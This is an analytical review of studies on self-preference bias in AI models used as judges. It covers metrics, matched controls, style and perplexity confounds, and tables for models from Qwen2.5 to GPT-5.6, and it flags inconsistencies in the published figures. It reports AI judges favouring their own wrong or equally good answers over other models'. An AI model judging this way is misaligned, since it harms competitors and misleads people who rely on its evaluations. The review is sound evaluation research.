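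Conditioning on quality can change a study's conclusion. In *AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring* (Xu, Li and Jiang, 2025), models from 2024 and earlier wrote the summary at the top of a résumé and then chose between summaries. DeepSeek-V3 had a demographic parity difference of 69 points against Llama 3.3-70B, so it picked its own summary about 84.5% of the time (own calculation). Adjusting statistically for features such as length, tone and vocabulary reduced the difference to 15.5 points. When human raters decided which summary was better, none of the three judges tested against other models had a statistically significant equal-opportunity bias.

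That last result is weak evidence of fairness, because each model comparison had only three raters, who saw 30 pairs each. For Llama 3.3-70B against GPT-4o, the estimate was 13 points, with a 95% interval from −22 to +47. The adjusted and human-rated figures also measure different things, although Xu, Li and Jiang call both equal opportunity. The adjusted figure is the demographic parity difference that their statistical model predicts for two summaries with identical measured features, so any difference in quality that those features miss still counts as self-preference.

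No metric built only from verdicts, authorship and a reference can show why a judge favours its own answers. Hardt and colleagues prove this with two imaginary lenders. One uses an applicant's group directly, and the other uses wealth, which differs between the groups and determines repayment. Group, score and repayment can have exactly the same joint distribution in both cases, so no test based on those three things can tell the lenders apart. Likewise, a judge that favours answers it recognises as its own could produce the same numbers in the four cells as one that favours familiar wording, which Wataoka and colleagues suspect is the real cause.

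The metric also depends on how accurate the human verdicts are. Yang and colleagues cite figures from Zheng and colleagues' study, in which two people agreed 81% to 82% of the time. Two voters who each erred independently on 10% of pairs would agree 82% of the time. If Chatbot Arena's voters erred that often at random, GPT-4's answers were really better in about 97% of comparisons, and most of its 278 apparent losses were voting mistakes. A perfect judge would then have an unjustified rate of 78% and an equal-opportunity bias of 0.78, well above GPT-4's. If voters erred on 5% of pairs, a perfect judge's bias would still be 0.36 (own calculations).

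Real voters probably make most of their mistakes on close pairs, so these figures are only a rough guide. But some of GPT-4's supposed errors look like differences of taste. In one case that Wataoka and colleagues picked at random, a user asked for a list of blue items. GPT-3.5 gave a list, while GPT-4 first explained that it could not see physical objects and then gave a similar one. The human voter preferred GPT-3.5's answer and GPT-4 preferred its own, so the comparison was among the 160.

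## When answers can be checked, how much self-preference is justified?

The disagreement over the list of blue items may be a matter of taste, but an answer key removes most of that doubt. Chen and colleagues drew questions from three tests: MATH500 for mathematics, MMLU for general knowledge (a sample of 1,000 questions) and MBPP+ for short Python programs. Their eleven judges were open models from the Qwen2.5, Llama 3 and Gemma 2 families, with 3 to 72 billion parameters. The seven opponents were Llama-3.2-1B, Gemma-2-2B, Phi-3.5, Mistral-7B, Mistral-Small, GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o. Newer models have since replaced all of these, so the rates below are historical, but researchers still use the method.

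The judges were not told who had written the answers. They replied with a single letter indicating the first answer, the second answer or a tie, and gave no explanation. If a judge's choices conflicted when the answers were shown in the opposite order, the verdict was a tie.

Keeping only the questions that exactly one of the two models answered correctly gives every comparison a clear winner. But it excludes pairs where both models are right, which happens often when both are strong, even though a judge's taste could decide those pairs on a leaderboard. The answer key also checks only the final result, so a mathematics answer that reaches the right number by faulty steps counts as correct. However, the judges' instructions for mathematics and multiple choice referred to "quality" and never mentioned correctness.

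Ties cause a further problem because a tie is never correct under the answer key. A judge that calls a tie has failed to find the correct answer but has not favoured itself, so a judge that called every pair a tie would have zero accuracy and no harmful self-preference.

### Two rates with different denominators

Chen and colleagues' "harmful self-preference propensity" is the unjustified self-preference rate, *c* / (*c* + *d*), with ties placed among the cases where the judge did not pick itself. They pair it with a "legitimate self-preference ratio", the share of the judge's picks of itself that were correct:

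legitimate ratio = *a* / (*a* + *c*).

This is easy to confuse with the justified rate, *a* / (*a* + *b*), which is a share of the cases where the judge's answer was better, not of the judge's picks.

The two published rates have different denominators, so they don't add up to 100%, and both can be high at once. Qwen2.5-72B, the largest judge, had a legitimate ratio of 96.57% on MATH500 according to the paper's text, or 97.3% according to its full results. It also picked its own wrong answer in 86% of the cases where the opponent was right.

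A hypothetical judge shows how this can happen. It always picks its own answer when that answer is correct, and it still picks its own answer four times out of five when that answer is wrong. Each row of the table covers 100 questions that exactly one of the two models answered correctly.

| Opponent | Judge correct | Opponent correct | Correct picks of itself | Wrong picks of itself | Legitimate ratio | Harmful propensity |
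|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | 95 | 5 | 95 | 4 | 96.0% | 80% |
| Equal | 50 | 50 | 50 | 40 | 55.6% | 80% |
| Strong | 20 | 80 | 20 | 64 | 23.8% | 80% |

Against the weak opponent, the judge is nearly always right to pick itself, because its own answer is rarely the wrong one. Its behaviour is the same in all three rows, but the legitimate ratio falls from 96% to 24% as the opponent improves.

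The published MMLU results contain a real case of this. When Qwen2.5-72B was wrong and Llama-3.2-1B, the weakest opponent, was right, Qwen picked its own answer every time, yet its legitimate ratio against Llama was 92.7%. Against GPT-4o, it picked its own answer in only 20.7% of such cases, but its legitimate ratio was 45.0%. Anyone who read only the legitimate ratio would conclude that the judge had treated GPT-4o worse than Llama.

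A high legitimate ratio is therefore weak evidence of good judgment. Against the weak opponent in the example, a judge that picked at random would have an expected ratio of 95%, as would one that always picked itself. The ratio should be compared with the base rate, and Qwen2.5-72B's was sometimes barely above it. When only Mistral-7B solved a mathematics problem, Qwen never picked Mistral's answer, so all of Qwen's correct verdicts were picks of itself. Those verdicts made up 98.8% of the comparisons, so Qwen's answer was the correct one at least that often. Always picking itself would have given Qwen a legitimate ratio of at least 98.8%, and its actual ratio was 99.1% (own calculation).

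Chen and colleagues conclude that strong models' preference for their own answers is mostly legitimate. This is true of the picks they counted, but it largely reflects how often those models were right. The conclusion would not hold if the same judges were compared with better opponents.

### How firm the 86% is

The harmful propensity doesn't depend on the base rate in this way, but the 86% is less reliable than it looks because it is an unweighted average over seven opponents. Qwen2.5-72B picked its own wrong answer 100% of the time against five of them, 53.3% against GPT-4o and 50.0% against Mistral-Small. A weak opponent is seldom right when Qwen is wrong, so some of the 100% rates probably come from only a few problems, yet each counts as much as the rate for GPT-4o.

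When Roytburg and colleagues reproduced the experiment, they had only 20 cases for this judge on MATH500, so one case could move the rate by up to five points. They measured the average probability the judge assigned to its own wrong answer, which was 54.1%. Giving each opponent equal weight, as Chen and colleagues did, would raise this to about 65% (own calculation from the six opponents with published figures), so the weighting explains part of the difference between 54% and 86%. Counting picks instead of probabilities probably explains much of the rest, since a judge that assigns its own answer a 60% probability in every case will always pick it.

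The published tables also contain a contradiction. On MATH500, Qwen2.5-3B has a legitimate ratio of 100% against Mistral-7B, which means it never picked its own answer when that answer was wrong. But its harmful propensity against the same opponent is 71.4%, which means it usually did pick its own answer in those cases. Qwen2.5-72B has the same problem against Phi-3.5, with 100% on both measures. Under the stated definitions, these figures can't come from the same verdicts. The judges may have been allowed to call a tie in one calculation but required to pick a winner in the other. If so, the harmful rates would be lower with ties allowed.

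Chen and colleagues present the 86% as much higher than the judge's overall self-win rate of 55%. These two numbers aren't comparable either, because the 55% includes problems that both models solved, where a tie is a sensible verdict but counts as a loss for the judge's own answer.

The problem remains even at 54%, because the judge still chose its own wrong answer over another model's correct one slightly more than half the time. But the judge had failed these problems itself, so it may have been unable to tell which answer was right, regardless of which model wrote it.

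### Reasoning before the verdict

If a judge picks its own wrong answers because it doesn't check them, making it reason first should help. Chen and colleagues tested this with five judges: Llama-3.1-8B, Llama-3.3-70B, and Qwen2.5 with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters. In one condition, these models wrote a short chain of reasoning before the verdict, typically 100 to 250 words or word fragments on the mathematics problems. In another, versions that DeepSeek had trained to reason at length wrote about 800 to 1,500. The table gives the five judges' average harmful propensity (own calculations from the published rates).

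| Task | No reasoning | Short reasoning | Long reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH500 | 50.2% | 29.3% | 21.7% |
| MMLU | 65.9% | 54.1% | 48.8% |
| MBPP+ | 52.2% | 32.0% | 11.1% |

The rate fell at both steps for every judge on every task, though by very different amounts. On MATH500, short reasoning lowered Qwen2.5-7B's rate from 56.9% to 19.3%, but Qwen2.5-32B's only from 71.0% to 56.2%.

The first step is the cleaner comparison because the judge and its answers stayed the same. The second step used reasoning models as judges, which wrote their own answers and made different mistakes, so the set of cases changed too. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B had a harmful rate of 5.4% on MBPP+, against 50.2% for Qwen2.5-32B without reasoning, but some of that difference may come from the kinds of mistakes each model made.

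A lower harmful rate also doesn't have to mean less favouritism, because a judge that works through a problem will find more of the correct answers, including its opponent's. To separate better judging from less bias, we would need to know how often the reasoning judges rejected their own correct answers, but Chen and colleagues published only the harmful rate for these conditions.

Roytburg and colleagues retested short reasoning with the same five judges and three tasks, and the clear benefit disappeared. Using average probabilities again, the harmful rate was lower with reasoning in only seven of the fifteen combinations of judge and task. The average rate hardly changed on MATH500 (37.8% without reasoning, 36.9% with it) or MBPP+ (30.9% and 28.7%), and on MMLU it rose from 56.3% to 60.2% (own calculations). The MMLU rate rose for four of the five judges, including Llama-3.1-8B, which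 went from 35.5% to 46.0%.

This retest is not a clean comparison because every judge's rates are based on different numbers of cases with and without reasoning. For Qwen2.5-32B on MMLU, there are 66 cases without reasoning and 765 with it. If the two sets contain different questions, some of the change may not be due to reasoning.

Subtracting how strongly each judge favoured other models' wrong answers changes the pattern again. On MMLU, the remaining self-preference fell with reasoning for all five judges (from 23.3 to 9.7 points for Llama-3.3-70B), even though the raw rate rose for four of them. On MATH500, the remaining self-preference rose for three of the five, including Qwen2.5-14B, which went from −2.8 to +18.4 points. Roytburg and colleagues call the findings inconsistent, which seems right on either measure.

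Tests on newer models don't settle how reasoning affects self-preference. Pombal and colleagues varied how much reasoning GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 did before checking whether answers had followed simple instructions, such as avoiding commas. They divided how often a judge passed its own failed answers by how often it passed those of unrelated models, so a ratio of 1 means no self-preference. GPT-5's ratio was 1.71 at low effort, 1.48 at medium and 1.60 at high, but the intervals were far too wide to show a trend. Claude's ratio rose from 0.98 at the default setting to 1.63 at high effort, while its accuracy rose from 84% to 92%.

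Claude's result shows how the two kinds of measure can move in opposite directions. If reasoning removes a judge's errors about other models' answers faster than its errors about its own, the harmful rate will fall and the ratio will rise. The judge is then both more accurate and more partial. But Claude's intervals overlap slightly, so this may not be what happened.

### Do the results carry over to open-ended tasks?

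The value of these experiments depends on whether judges behave the same way on work that has no answer key. Chen and colleagues expect that they do, for two reasons. First, the likely causes of self-preference, such as a preference for familiar phrasing or side effects of training, lie in the model rather than the task. Second, open-ended work often has parts that can be checked. Judging a persuasive essay, for instance, involves checking its facts and logic as well as assessing its style.

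The first reason depends on familiar phrasing or training being what makes judges pick their own wrong answers in mathematics, which the experiment doesn't show. A judge that has made an algebraic mistake may repeat it when checking the answer, so its own result looks right. There is no obvious equivalent when a judge chooses between two polite emails. Roytburg and colleagues found some support for this difference. Their control for poor judging removed about 99% of the measured self-preference on MATH500, but 79% on the general requests in AlpacaEval and 68% on TruthfulQA. MMLU is an exception, since most judges kept a clear preference for their own answers there even though the test has an answer key.

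The second reason is sound, but only for the checkable parts of the essay. It hardly applies to a judge's choice between two essays whose facts are both correct, and the experiment excluded the equivalent pairs.

Self-preference does occur in open-ended work. In the clinical study by Ansari and colleagues, every judge, including those whose answers rarely came first, ranked its own answers more favourably than outside judges did. Removing the scoring criteria did not weaken the effect. But it is doubtful whether a judge's result on a checkable task predicts its result on an open-ended one.

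Pombal and colleagues provide the most direct evidence because they ran the same twelve judges on both kinds of task, using programming problems checked by unit tests and the medical answers described earlier.

| Judge | Ratio on programming | Ratio on medical advice |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 20.15 | 1.54 |
| GPT-oss-120B | 5.97 | 1.00 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 1.78 | 0.93 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 1.34 | 0.71 |
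| Qwen3-235B | 0.83 | 1.12 |

GPT-5 favoured itself on both tasks, though to very different degrees. Llama 4 Maverick was more lenient towards its own failures than towards others' in programming and less lenient in medicine, and neither result is likely to be due to chance. Across all twelve judges, the rank correlation between the two columns is −0.08 (own calculation), so how judges ranked on self-preference in programming did not help predict how they ranked in medicine.

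The medical reference was a panel vote that included every judge's family, so it may hide some self-preference. When Pombal and colleagues left out the family of the judge under test, GPT-oss-120B's ratio rose from 1.00 to 1.26. But the correlation rises only to 0.19 (own calculation), which is still weak for twelve judges. The two tasks also differ in subject, so some of the mismatch may come from the difference between programming and medicine rather than from whether a task has an answer key.

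The benefit of reasoning may not carry over either. Chen and colleagues found it was smallest on MMLU, where answers depend more on knowledge than on reasoning, and they suggest that reasoning helps most on tasks that require a lot of it. Chen, Wang and colleagues included DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, the judge with the very low harmful rate in programming, in their open-ended tests. They conclude that reasoning models are not necessarily less biased than ordinary ones.

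Chen and colleagues advise testing how well a model answers questions in a field before using it as a judge there. This is good advice in fields with an answer key, since a judge that is seldom wrong has few wrong answers of its own to favour. In fields without one, they suggest relying on the model's performance on simpler tasks that can be checked. That may well identify a competent judge, but Pombal and colleagues' evidence indicates that it won't identify an impartial one.

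## Would the judge have favoured another model's equally weak answer?

When a judge prefers its own wrong answer to another model's right one, it may be favouring itself, or it may be unable to tell which answer is right. One way to check is to replace the judge's answer with a third model's wrong answer and see whether the verdict changes. Roytburg and colleagues built this matched control and applied it to four earlier studies, testing 37,448 pairs of answers.

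### Swapping the wrong answer

The control uses only the questions on which the reference prefers the opponent's answer to the judge's. For each of these questions, the procedure is:

1. The judge compares its own losing answer with the opponent's better one, in both orders. Its average probability of choosing its own answer is recorded.
2. The researchers look for other models whose answers to the same question also lost to the opponent's. These answers are the stand-ins.
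3. The judge compares each stand-in with the same opponent's answer, and the researchers average the probabilities it gives the stand-ins.
4. They subtract the stand-ins' average from the probability for the judge's own answer.

Suppose a judge gives its own wrong answer a 60% chance of being the better one, and gives two other models' wrong answers 50% and 40%. The other models' average is 45%, so the difference is 15 percentage points. If the judge had given all three answers 60%, the difference would be zero, even if its judgment was poor.

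The mean difference over all questions is the estimate of self-preference. A paired *t*-test divides this mean by its standard error to check whether chance could explain it. Pairing helps because a question is equally hard in both comparisons, so its difficulty largely cancels out.

### How much self-preference is left

The table shows five results, all for models from 2024 or earlier. QuALITY is a reading comprehension test. The column for other models' answers was calculated for this report from the published figures.

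| Judge and task | Own losing answers | Other models' losing answers | Difference | Cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B, MMLU | 65.4% | 42.1% | +23.3 | 58 |
| Qwen2.5-72B, MATH500 | 54.1% | 34.1% | +20.0 | 20 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, MATH500 | 32.9% | 37.6% | −4.7 | 129 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, QuALITY | 33.5% | 41.1% | −7.6 | 2,341 |
| GPT-4, CNN/DailyMail | 49.2% | 67.0% | −17.8 | 59 |

Qwen2.5-72B seems to favour itself in mathematics, though with only 20 cases the 95% interval runs from roughly 10 to 30 points (calculated here from the published *p*-value). Llama-3.1-8B picked its own wrong answers fairly often, but it would have picked other models' wrong answers slightly more often.

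Roytburg and colleagues conclude that poor judgment accounts for 89.6% of measured self-preference on average, leaving 10.4%. The 89.6% is the average percentage by which the control lowers the raw rate, over the 50 combinations of judge and task outside news summaries. Including the four news-summary results would raise it to 93.5% (own calculations). On the conference website, the figure is described in two other ways, which are inconsistent with this and with each other. In the abstract, Roytburg and colleagues say that the examples that stay significant cover 89.6% of the preference. The earlier statement that those examples accounted for most of the preference comes from this abstract, and the results table does not support it. According to the lay summary on the same page, true self-preference is absent in 89.6% of reported instances.

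The 10.4% is still easy to misread because it comes from dividing a difference by a rate. Qwen2.5-72B's change from 54.1% to 20.0 points counts as a 63% reduction, yet the judge gave its own wrong answers more than one and a half times the probability it gave other models'. Judges that gave their own wrong answers a lower probability than other models' count as reductions of more than 100%, which raises the average reduction further. Comparing the two rates directly is clearer. Across the 33 combinations on MATH500, MMLU and MBPP+, judges gave their own wrong answers an average probability of 40.4% and other models' 36.0% (own calculation). The average difference is 4.4 points, but individual results range from −12.6 to +23.3.

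About half of the results remain statistically significant. Whether a result is significant depends partly on the number of cases. Qwen2.5-7B's difference of 9.4 points on MATH500, based on 29 cases, narrowly misses significance, while Llama-3.1-8B's difference of 1.0 point on MBPP+, based on 107 cases, is significant.

The paper also reports inconsistent figures for Llama-3.1-8B on AlpacaEval. According to the text, the control lowered its rate from 49% to 3.2%, taking it from the most biased judge to the second least biased. The results table gives 39.1% before the control and 6.8 points after it. The separate results for each opponent fit the table but not the text, ranging from 38.8% to 41.5% before the control and from 5.2 to 14.8 points after it.

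Qwen2.5-72B's 54.1% on MATH500 and the 86% that Chen and colleagues reported were calculated differently, and the control has nothing to do with the gap between them. The two studies weight the opponents differently, and the 54.1% averages probabilities while the 86% counts picks. Averaging and counting can give very different results. When Llama-3.2-1B was right and Qwen was wrong, Qwen picked its own answer 100% of the time, but with an average probability of only 61.5%. Against Mistral-Small, the figures were 50.0% and 21.2%. Chen and colleagues' merging rule may widen the gap, because it counts a pick in one order and a tie in the other as a full pick.

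### Are the stand-ins equally weak?

The control ensures that the judge's answer and the stand-in both lost to the opponent's answer, but not that they lost by the same margin. If the stand-ins came closer to winning, a fair judge would give them higher probabilities than it gave its own answers, and would appear biased against its own answers.

The stand-ins for GPT-4's news summaries came from Llama-3.1-405B, DeepSeek-V3 and Hermes-3-405B, all newer models, whose losing summaries may have been better than GPT-4's. GPT-4 gave these summaries an average probability of 67.0%, so it tended to prefer them to summaries that the reference had rated higher. The result of −17.8 points may therefore reflect the choice of stand-ins and the reference more than how GPT-4 treats its own work.

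Roytburg and colleagues checked whether judges and their stand-ins were generally of similar ability. Judges' win rates correlated at about 0.85 with their stand-ins' average win rates, so strong judges mostly had strong stand-ins. Leaving out stand-ins from the judge's own family changed the average difference by only about 0.3 points. These checks are reassuring about the averages, but they don't show that the judge's and stand-in's answers to any particular question were equally weak.

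A stand-in can also make a different mistake from the judge's. If the judge repeats its own mistake when checking the answers, it will count the stand-in's answer as wrong but not its own, and the control will show self-preference even if authorship has no effect on the verdict. To test for this, Roytburg and colleagues kept only the stand-ins that had reached the same wrong final answer as the judge. In a separate check, they used only the two models closest to the judge in overall accuracy. The table gives the average difference over MATH500, MMLU and MBPP+, in points, for five of the eleven judges.

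| Judge | All stand-ins | Same wrong answer | Two closest models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-72B | +12.8 | +7.9 | +7.9 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | +11.6 | +11.8 | +3.9 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | +4.4 | +13.5 | +2.1 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | +0.8 | −3.1 | −3.9 |
| Gemma-2-27B | −6.8 | −4.1 | +3.2 |

Roytburg and colleagues consider the three methods consistent. The average over all eleven judges is within 0.3 points of zero under each method (own calculation), but for four judges the difference changes sign under at least one of the stricter methods. Only the first three judges in the table have a positive difference under all of them. Qwen2.5-72B's difference falls but doesn't disappear when the stand-ins share its wrong answer, so repeating its own mistake probably explains only part of its self-preference.

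This check has another problem. Gemma-2-27B averages −6.8 points over the three tests with all stand-ins, but its scores on the same tests in the main results are +1.4, +0.9 and +8.4. A weighted average of three positive numbers can't be negative, so the two tables can't be based on the same cases.

Roytburg and colleagues also argue from the judges' uncertainty, measured as entropy, which is highest when a judge gives each answer a 50% probability and zero when it is certain. Judges were about as uncertain when assessing their own losing answers as when assessing the stand-ins. They take this as a sign that favouritism didn't cause the votes. But entropy doesn't depend on which answer the judge prefers. A judge that gave its own wrong answers a 70% probability and the stand-ins 30% would have an entropy of about 0.88 bits in both cases, despite a 40-point self-preference (own calculation).

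### Comparing answers of equal quality

Yang and colleagues match answers by score instead of by whether they won or lost. They had 20 models answer 100 requests from AlpacaEval. Two other models, GPT-5 Chat and Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored every answer from 0 to 10 on relevance, accuracy, depth, logic and clarity, in steps of 0.25. Two answers count as equal if their average scores differ by no more than 0.25. When asked for an easy way to clean a showerhead, for example, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Kimi K2 Thinking both suggested tying a bag of vinegar around it. Their answers scored 9.25 and 9.375, so they form an equal-quality pair.

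Each judge then compared its own answer with every equally good answer, in both orders. Yang and colleagues measured how often the judge chose its own answer both times, then subtracted a baseline. For the baseline, the judge compared answers by two other models. Yang and colleagues designated one of these answers as the target and measured how often the judge picked it in both orders. All three answers, including the judge's own, had to be within 0.25 of one another in quality.

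The results range from +30.7 points for LongCat-Flash-Chat, which picked its own answer 74.1% of the time against a baseline of 43.4%, to −22.9 points for Claude Sonnet 4.5 (19.3% against 42.2%). Seventeen of the 20 models had a statistically significant preference for or against their own answers. When the band varies from zero to 0.75, LongCat's result stays between +26.6 and +33.6 points and Claude's between −19.6 and −22.8.

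When GPT-5 Chat and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored the same answer, their scores differed by 0.54 on average, more than twice the width of the band. To check the band, three experts grouped 1,000 answers by quality, and their groupings agreed with it on 79.8% of pairs, even though Yang and colleagues had deliberately chosen close cases. The band therefore seems reasonable on average, but many of the pairs it treats as equal will not be.

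Those errors don't cancel out if one model usually writes better answers. The correlation between the two sets of scores was 0.66, which suggests a reliability of about 0.79 for their average. If a judge's answers score one point higher than another model's on average, they will still tend to be about 0.2 points better in pairs scored as equal (own calculations). As in the earlier regression, noise makes a strong model look biased toward itself. This can't explain the result for Claude, which picked its own answers less often than the baseline even though they scored highly.

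### What the baseline corrects for

Subtracting the baseline as Yang and colleagues define it doesn't remove the effect of general preferences, such as a preference for long answers, though they say it does (own derivation). The baseline includes every pair of other models' answers twice, with each answer as the target once. If the judge picks the same answer in both orders, it picks the target in one of the two cases. If its verdict reverses with the order, it picks the target in neither. The baseline is therefore half the share of pairs on which the judge's verdict is consistent, whatever kind of answer it prefers.

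Let *c* be the share of consistent verdicts, and assume it is the same for pairs that include the judge's own answer. If the judge picks its own answer in a share *p* of those consistent verdicts, then

measured self-preference = *cp* − *c*/2 = *c*(*p* − ½).

The baseline thus corrects for indecision, which lowers the neutral rate when both orders must agree, but not for a judge's preference for some feature of the answers, such as length. If a judge always picks the longer answer, and its own answer is longer in 80% of equal-quality pairs, it will pick its own answer 80% of the time, against a baseline of 50%. Its measured self-preference will be +30 points, almost the same as LongCat's, even though it ignores authorship (own calculation).

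In the formula, a judge's indecision also shrinks the result. The last two columns below are this report's own calculations from the published rates, assuming that *c* is the same for both kinds of pair. All five judges passed Yang and colleagues' test of whether a judge can recognise a much better answer.

| Judge | Measured self-preference | Consistent verdicts (*c*) | Share of these for its own answer (*p*) |
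|---|---|---|---|
| LongCat-Flash-Chat | +30.7 | 87% | 85% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | +22.6 | 68% | 83% |
| Grok-4-Fast | +3.5 | 67% | 55% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | −15.1 | 54% | 22% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | −22.9 | 84% | 23% |

When their verdicts were consistent, LongCat and DeepSeek-V3.2 favoured their own answers almost equally often. LongCat appears considerably more biased because DeepSeek reversed its verdict more often. The same is true of Claude and Llama-3.3-70B in the other direction.

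Yang and colleagues can't have used every pair that their definition includes. LongCat had about 13 equally good competitors per question, which would give up to 156 ordered pairs each time, but the paper reports only 890 baseline pairs for all 100 questions and doesn't explain how they were chosen. If the pairs and targets were chosen at random, the expected baseline is still half the share of consistent verdicts. If some models were the target more often than others, the judge's preference for those models would affect the baseline, but the baseline still wouldn't correct for the judge's preference for its own style. None of the published baselines exceeds 43.4%, which is compatible with random selection but doesn't prove it.

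Indecision also makes it harder to interpret the effect of the remedy that Yang and colleagues tested. They told four judges with high self-preference to compare the answers on each of the five qualities before deciding, which lowered measured self-preference by an average of 31.5%. The judges could still recognise much better answers. But more reversed verdicts would also have lowered the measure, and the paper doesn't report how the number of reversals changed.

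### Should style be held fixed too?

Both controls replace the judge's answer with one written in another model's style, so a preference for the judge's own style still counts as self-preference. Roytburg and colleagues suggest that style may explain why so much self-preference remained on MMLU, where judges may favour ways of arguing they learned in training.

One way to hold style roughly fixed is to compare answers that are equally familiar to the judge. Wataoka and colleagues measure familiarity with perplexity, which shows how predictable a model finds a text. For a text of *N* words or word fragments,

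perplexity = exp(−(1/*N*) Σ log *p*(word *n* | request and earlier words)).

Perplexity measures how unpredictable a model finds a text. If the model gives every word a probability of one in ten, the perplexity is 10. A model usually assigns low perplexity to its own answers because it wrote them by choosing words it considered likely.

Wataoka and colleagues tested this on six of their eight judges, leaving out GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 because they couldn't obtain perplexities for them. They grouped pairs of answers by the difference in perplexity and calculated, for each group, how often the judge picked the first answer in the pair. Four of the six judges (Vicuna-13B, Vicuna-7B, Koala-13B and a model from the Open Assistant project) favoured the more predictable answer more strongly than human voters did.

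They then separated the pairs that included the judge's own answer from those that didn't. For the same four judges, win rates were similar in both sets when the difference in perplexity was the same. These judges favoured their own answers about as much as equally familiar answers by other models, so their self-preference largely disappeared once perplexity was taken into account.

This evidence is suggestive but limited. The models are obsolete, and only two of the four, Vicuna-13B and Koala-13B, had shown much self-preference. GPT-4, which had shown the most, wasn't tested. Wataoka and colleagues compared the win rates on graphs but didn't estimate how much self-preference remained. In the study of model families described earlier, adjusting for predictability removed 61% of the family effect, so familiarity may not be the whole explanation.

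If familiarity does explain self-preference, one interpretation is that style is a confound: it accompanies authorship, so its effect is mistaken for an effect of authorship. On this view, the judge would favour another model's answers just as much as its own if that model imitated its style perfectly. It would be misleading to say that such a judge favours its answers because they are its own, and even more misleading to treat its verdicts as evidence that it recognises itself. To test either claim, researchers need to hold style fixed.

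The other interpretation is that the bias works through style. The judge's answers are familiar to it because it wrote them, so adjusting for familiarity removes the effect the researcher wanted to measure. Suppose a judge compares its own answers with those of an equally good opponent, and familiarity adds 0.4 to the score it gives its own. Under the sigmoid formula used for the reference gap, it will pick its own answer 59.9% of the time, compared with 50% if the opponent's answers were equally familiar (own calculation). The adjusted figure correctly shows that authorship has no effect apart from familiarity. But the opponent's real answers aren't equally familiar, so in every hundred comparisons the opponent still loses about ten that it should have won.

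Training may also shape both how a model writes and how it judges. Wataoka and colleagues looked at cases where GPT-4 preferred its own answer and people didn't, and found that the disagreement was often about style rather than clear factual errors. If training taught GPT-4 that a good answer states its limits first, as its answer about blue items did, it would both write such answers and reward them. It would apply the same standard to every model, but that standard would still favour GPT-4.

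A judge's preference for a style is a bias only to the extent that the judge gives the style more credit than the reference does. If users also value clear structure, for example, a judge should reward it, even if the judge's own answers are well structured. Adjusting for all differences in style would therefore also remove some real differences in quality.

The second interpretation is more useful for a leaderboard or a training reward, because a competitor is harmed whether the judge recognises its own answer or just likes the wording. Claims about self-recognition require holding style fixed, as in the label experiment, where judges scored the same selection differently depending on who was said to have made it.

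The distinction also affects which remedies can work. Hiding the models' names won't help if the judge is responding to wording. Wataoka and colleagues suggest using several judges and giving less weight to a judge's verdict on answers it finds highly predictable. This would also reduce the advantage of other models that write like the judge. But if an answer is predictable because it is correct and clearly written, the same rule would give less weight to a sound verdict.

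## Can one set of judgments show strong, weak and no bias?

Yes, and the clearest example is the clinical study by Ansari and colleagues, who computed three measures of self-preference from the same judgments. GPT-5.6 Terra strongly favours its own answers by one measure but marks them down by another.

The study used two models from each of four developers: GPT-5.6 Sol and Terra (OpenAI), Claude Opus 5 and Sonnet 5 (Anthropic), Gemini 3.1 Pro and 3.7 Flash (Google), and Qwen 3.5 122B and 3.8 27B (Alibaba). American physicians in 30 specialties had asked the 620 questions on OpenEvidence, a clinical question-answering service. The judges saw the answers unlabelled and in random order. They scored each answer from 0 to 5 on accuracy, clinical utility, source quality, verifiability and completeness, and ranked the answers without ties.

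### Three measures

The main measure, Answer Rank Bias, takes one answer and compares the rank its author gave it with the ranks the other seven judges gave it:

rank bias = mean rank from the other judges − rank from the author.

If the other judges place an answer fifth on average and its author places it third, the rank bias is +2.

Answer Score Bias makes the same comparison with the mean of the five scores:

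score bias = score from the author − mean score from the other judges.

The order of subtraction is reversed because a higher score is better but a higher rank number is worse. A positive result means self-preference in both cases.

The third measure, Own-Answer Win Rate, is the self-win rate.

| Judge | Rank bias (places) | Score bias (points) | Self-win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | +2.94 | +0.32 | 89.5% |
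| GPT-5.6 Terra | +2.22 | −0.75 | 93.7% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | +1.24 | +0.67 | 73.7% |
| Claude Opus 5 | +0.97 | +0.02 | 99.4% |
| Qwen 3.5 122B | +0.73 | +0.64 | 30.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | +0.68 | +0.55 | 56.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | +0.65 | −0.09 | 59.8% |
| Qwen 3.8 27B | +0.32 | 0.00 | 18.8% |

All eight judges favour themselves on rank, by 1.22 places on average (95% interval 1.18 to 1.26). On scores, four clearly favour themselves, two clearly mark themselves down, and two show a bias close to zero. The self-win rate is above 50% for six judges and well below it for the two Qwen models. The top judge also differs in each column (Sol, Gemini 3.7 Flash and Opus).

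### Why the measures disagree

Terra's score bias is probably negative because Terra scores harshly, which lowers a judge's score bias but doesn't affect its ranks. The published averages imply that Terra gave its own answers about 3.67 points out of 5, while the other judges gave them about 4.42 (own calculation). But Terra ranked its own answers above 93.7% of competitors. Unless its rankings were inconsistent with its scores, it must have scored most of the other answers below 3.67, although the eight judges gave those answers an average of 4.00.

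Severity cancels out in the average over all eight judges, as long as each judge is equally harsh on every answer. A harsh judge lowers its own score bias, but it also lowers the "other judges" score for the seven other models, which raises their score biases by the same total amount. The average score bias is +0.17 points (own calculation), so the judges tended to score their own answers generously. This is small on a five-point scale, but the average scores of the five models ranked between Opus and the Qwens span only 0.25 points.

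For Opus, the 99.4% mostly reflects good answers, since the other judges also ranked them above about 85.5% of competitors (own calculation). Opus's answers already averaged 4.62 points, so its score bias could have reached only about 0.38 even if every answer had received a perfect score.

Qwen 3.5 122B is the opposite case. It ranked its own answers above 30.2% of competitors, while the other judges ranked them above only about 20%, so it judged its answers more favourably than they did. Measured against an even split, the same 30.2% would suggest that it marks itself down. Its score bias of +0.64 could be favouritism or general leniency, and the score alone is not enough to tell which.

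### Rank bias as a reference gap

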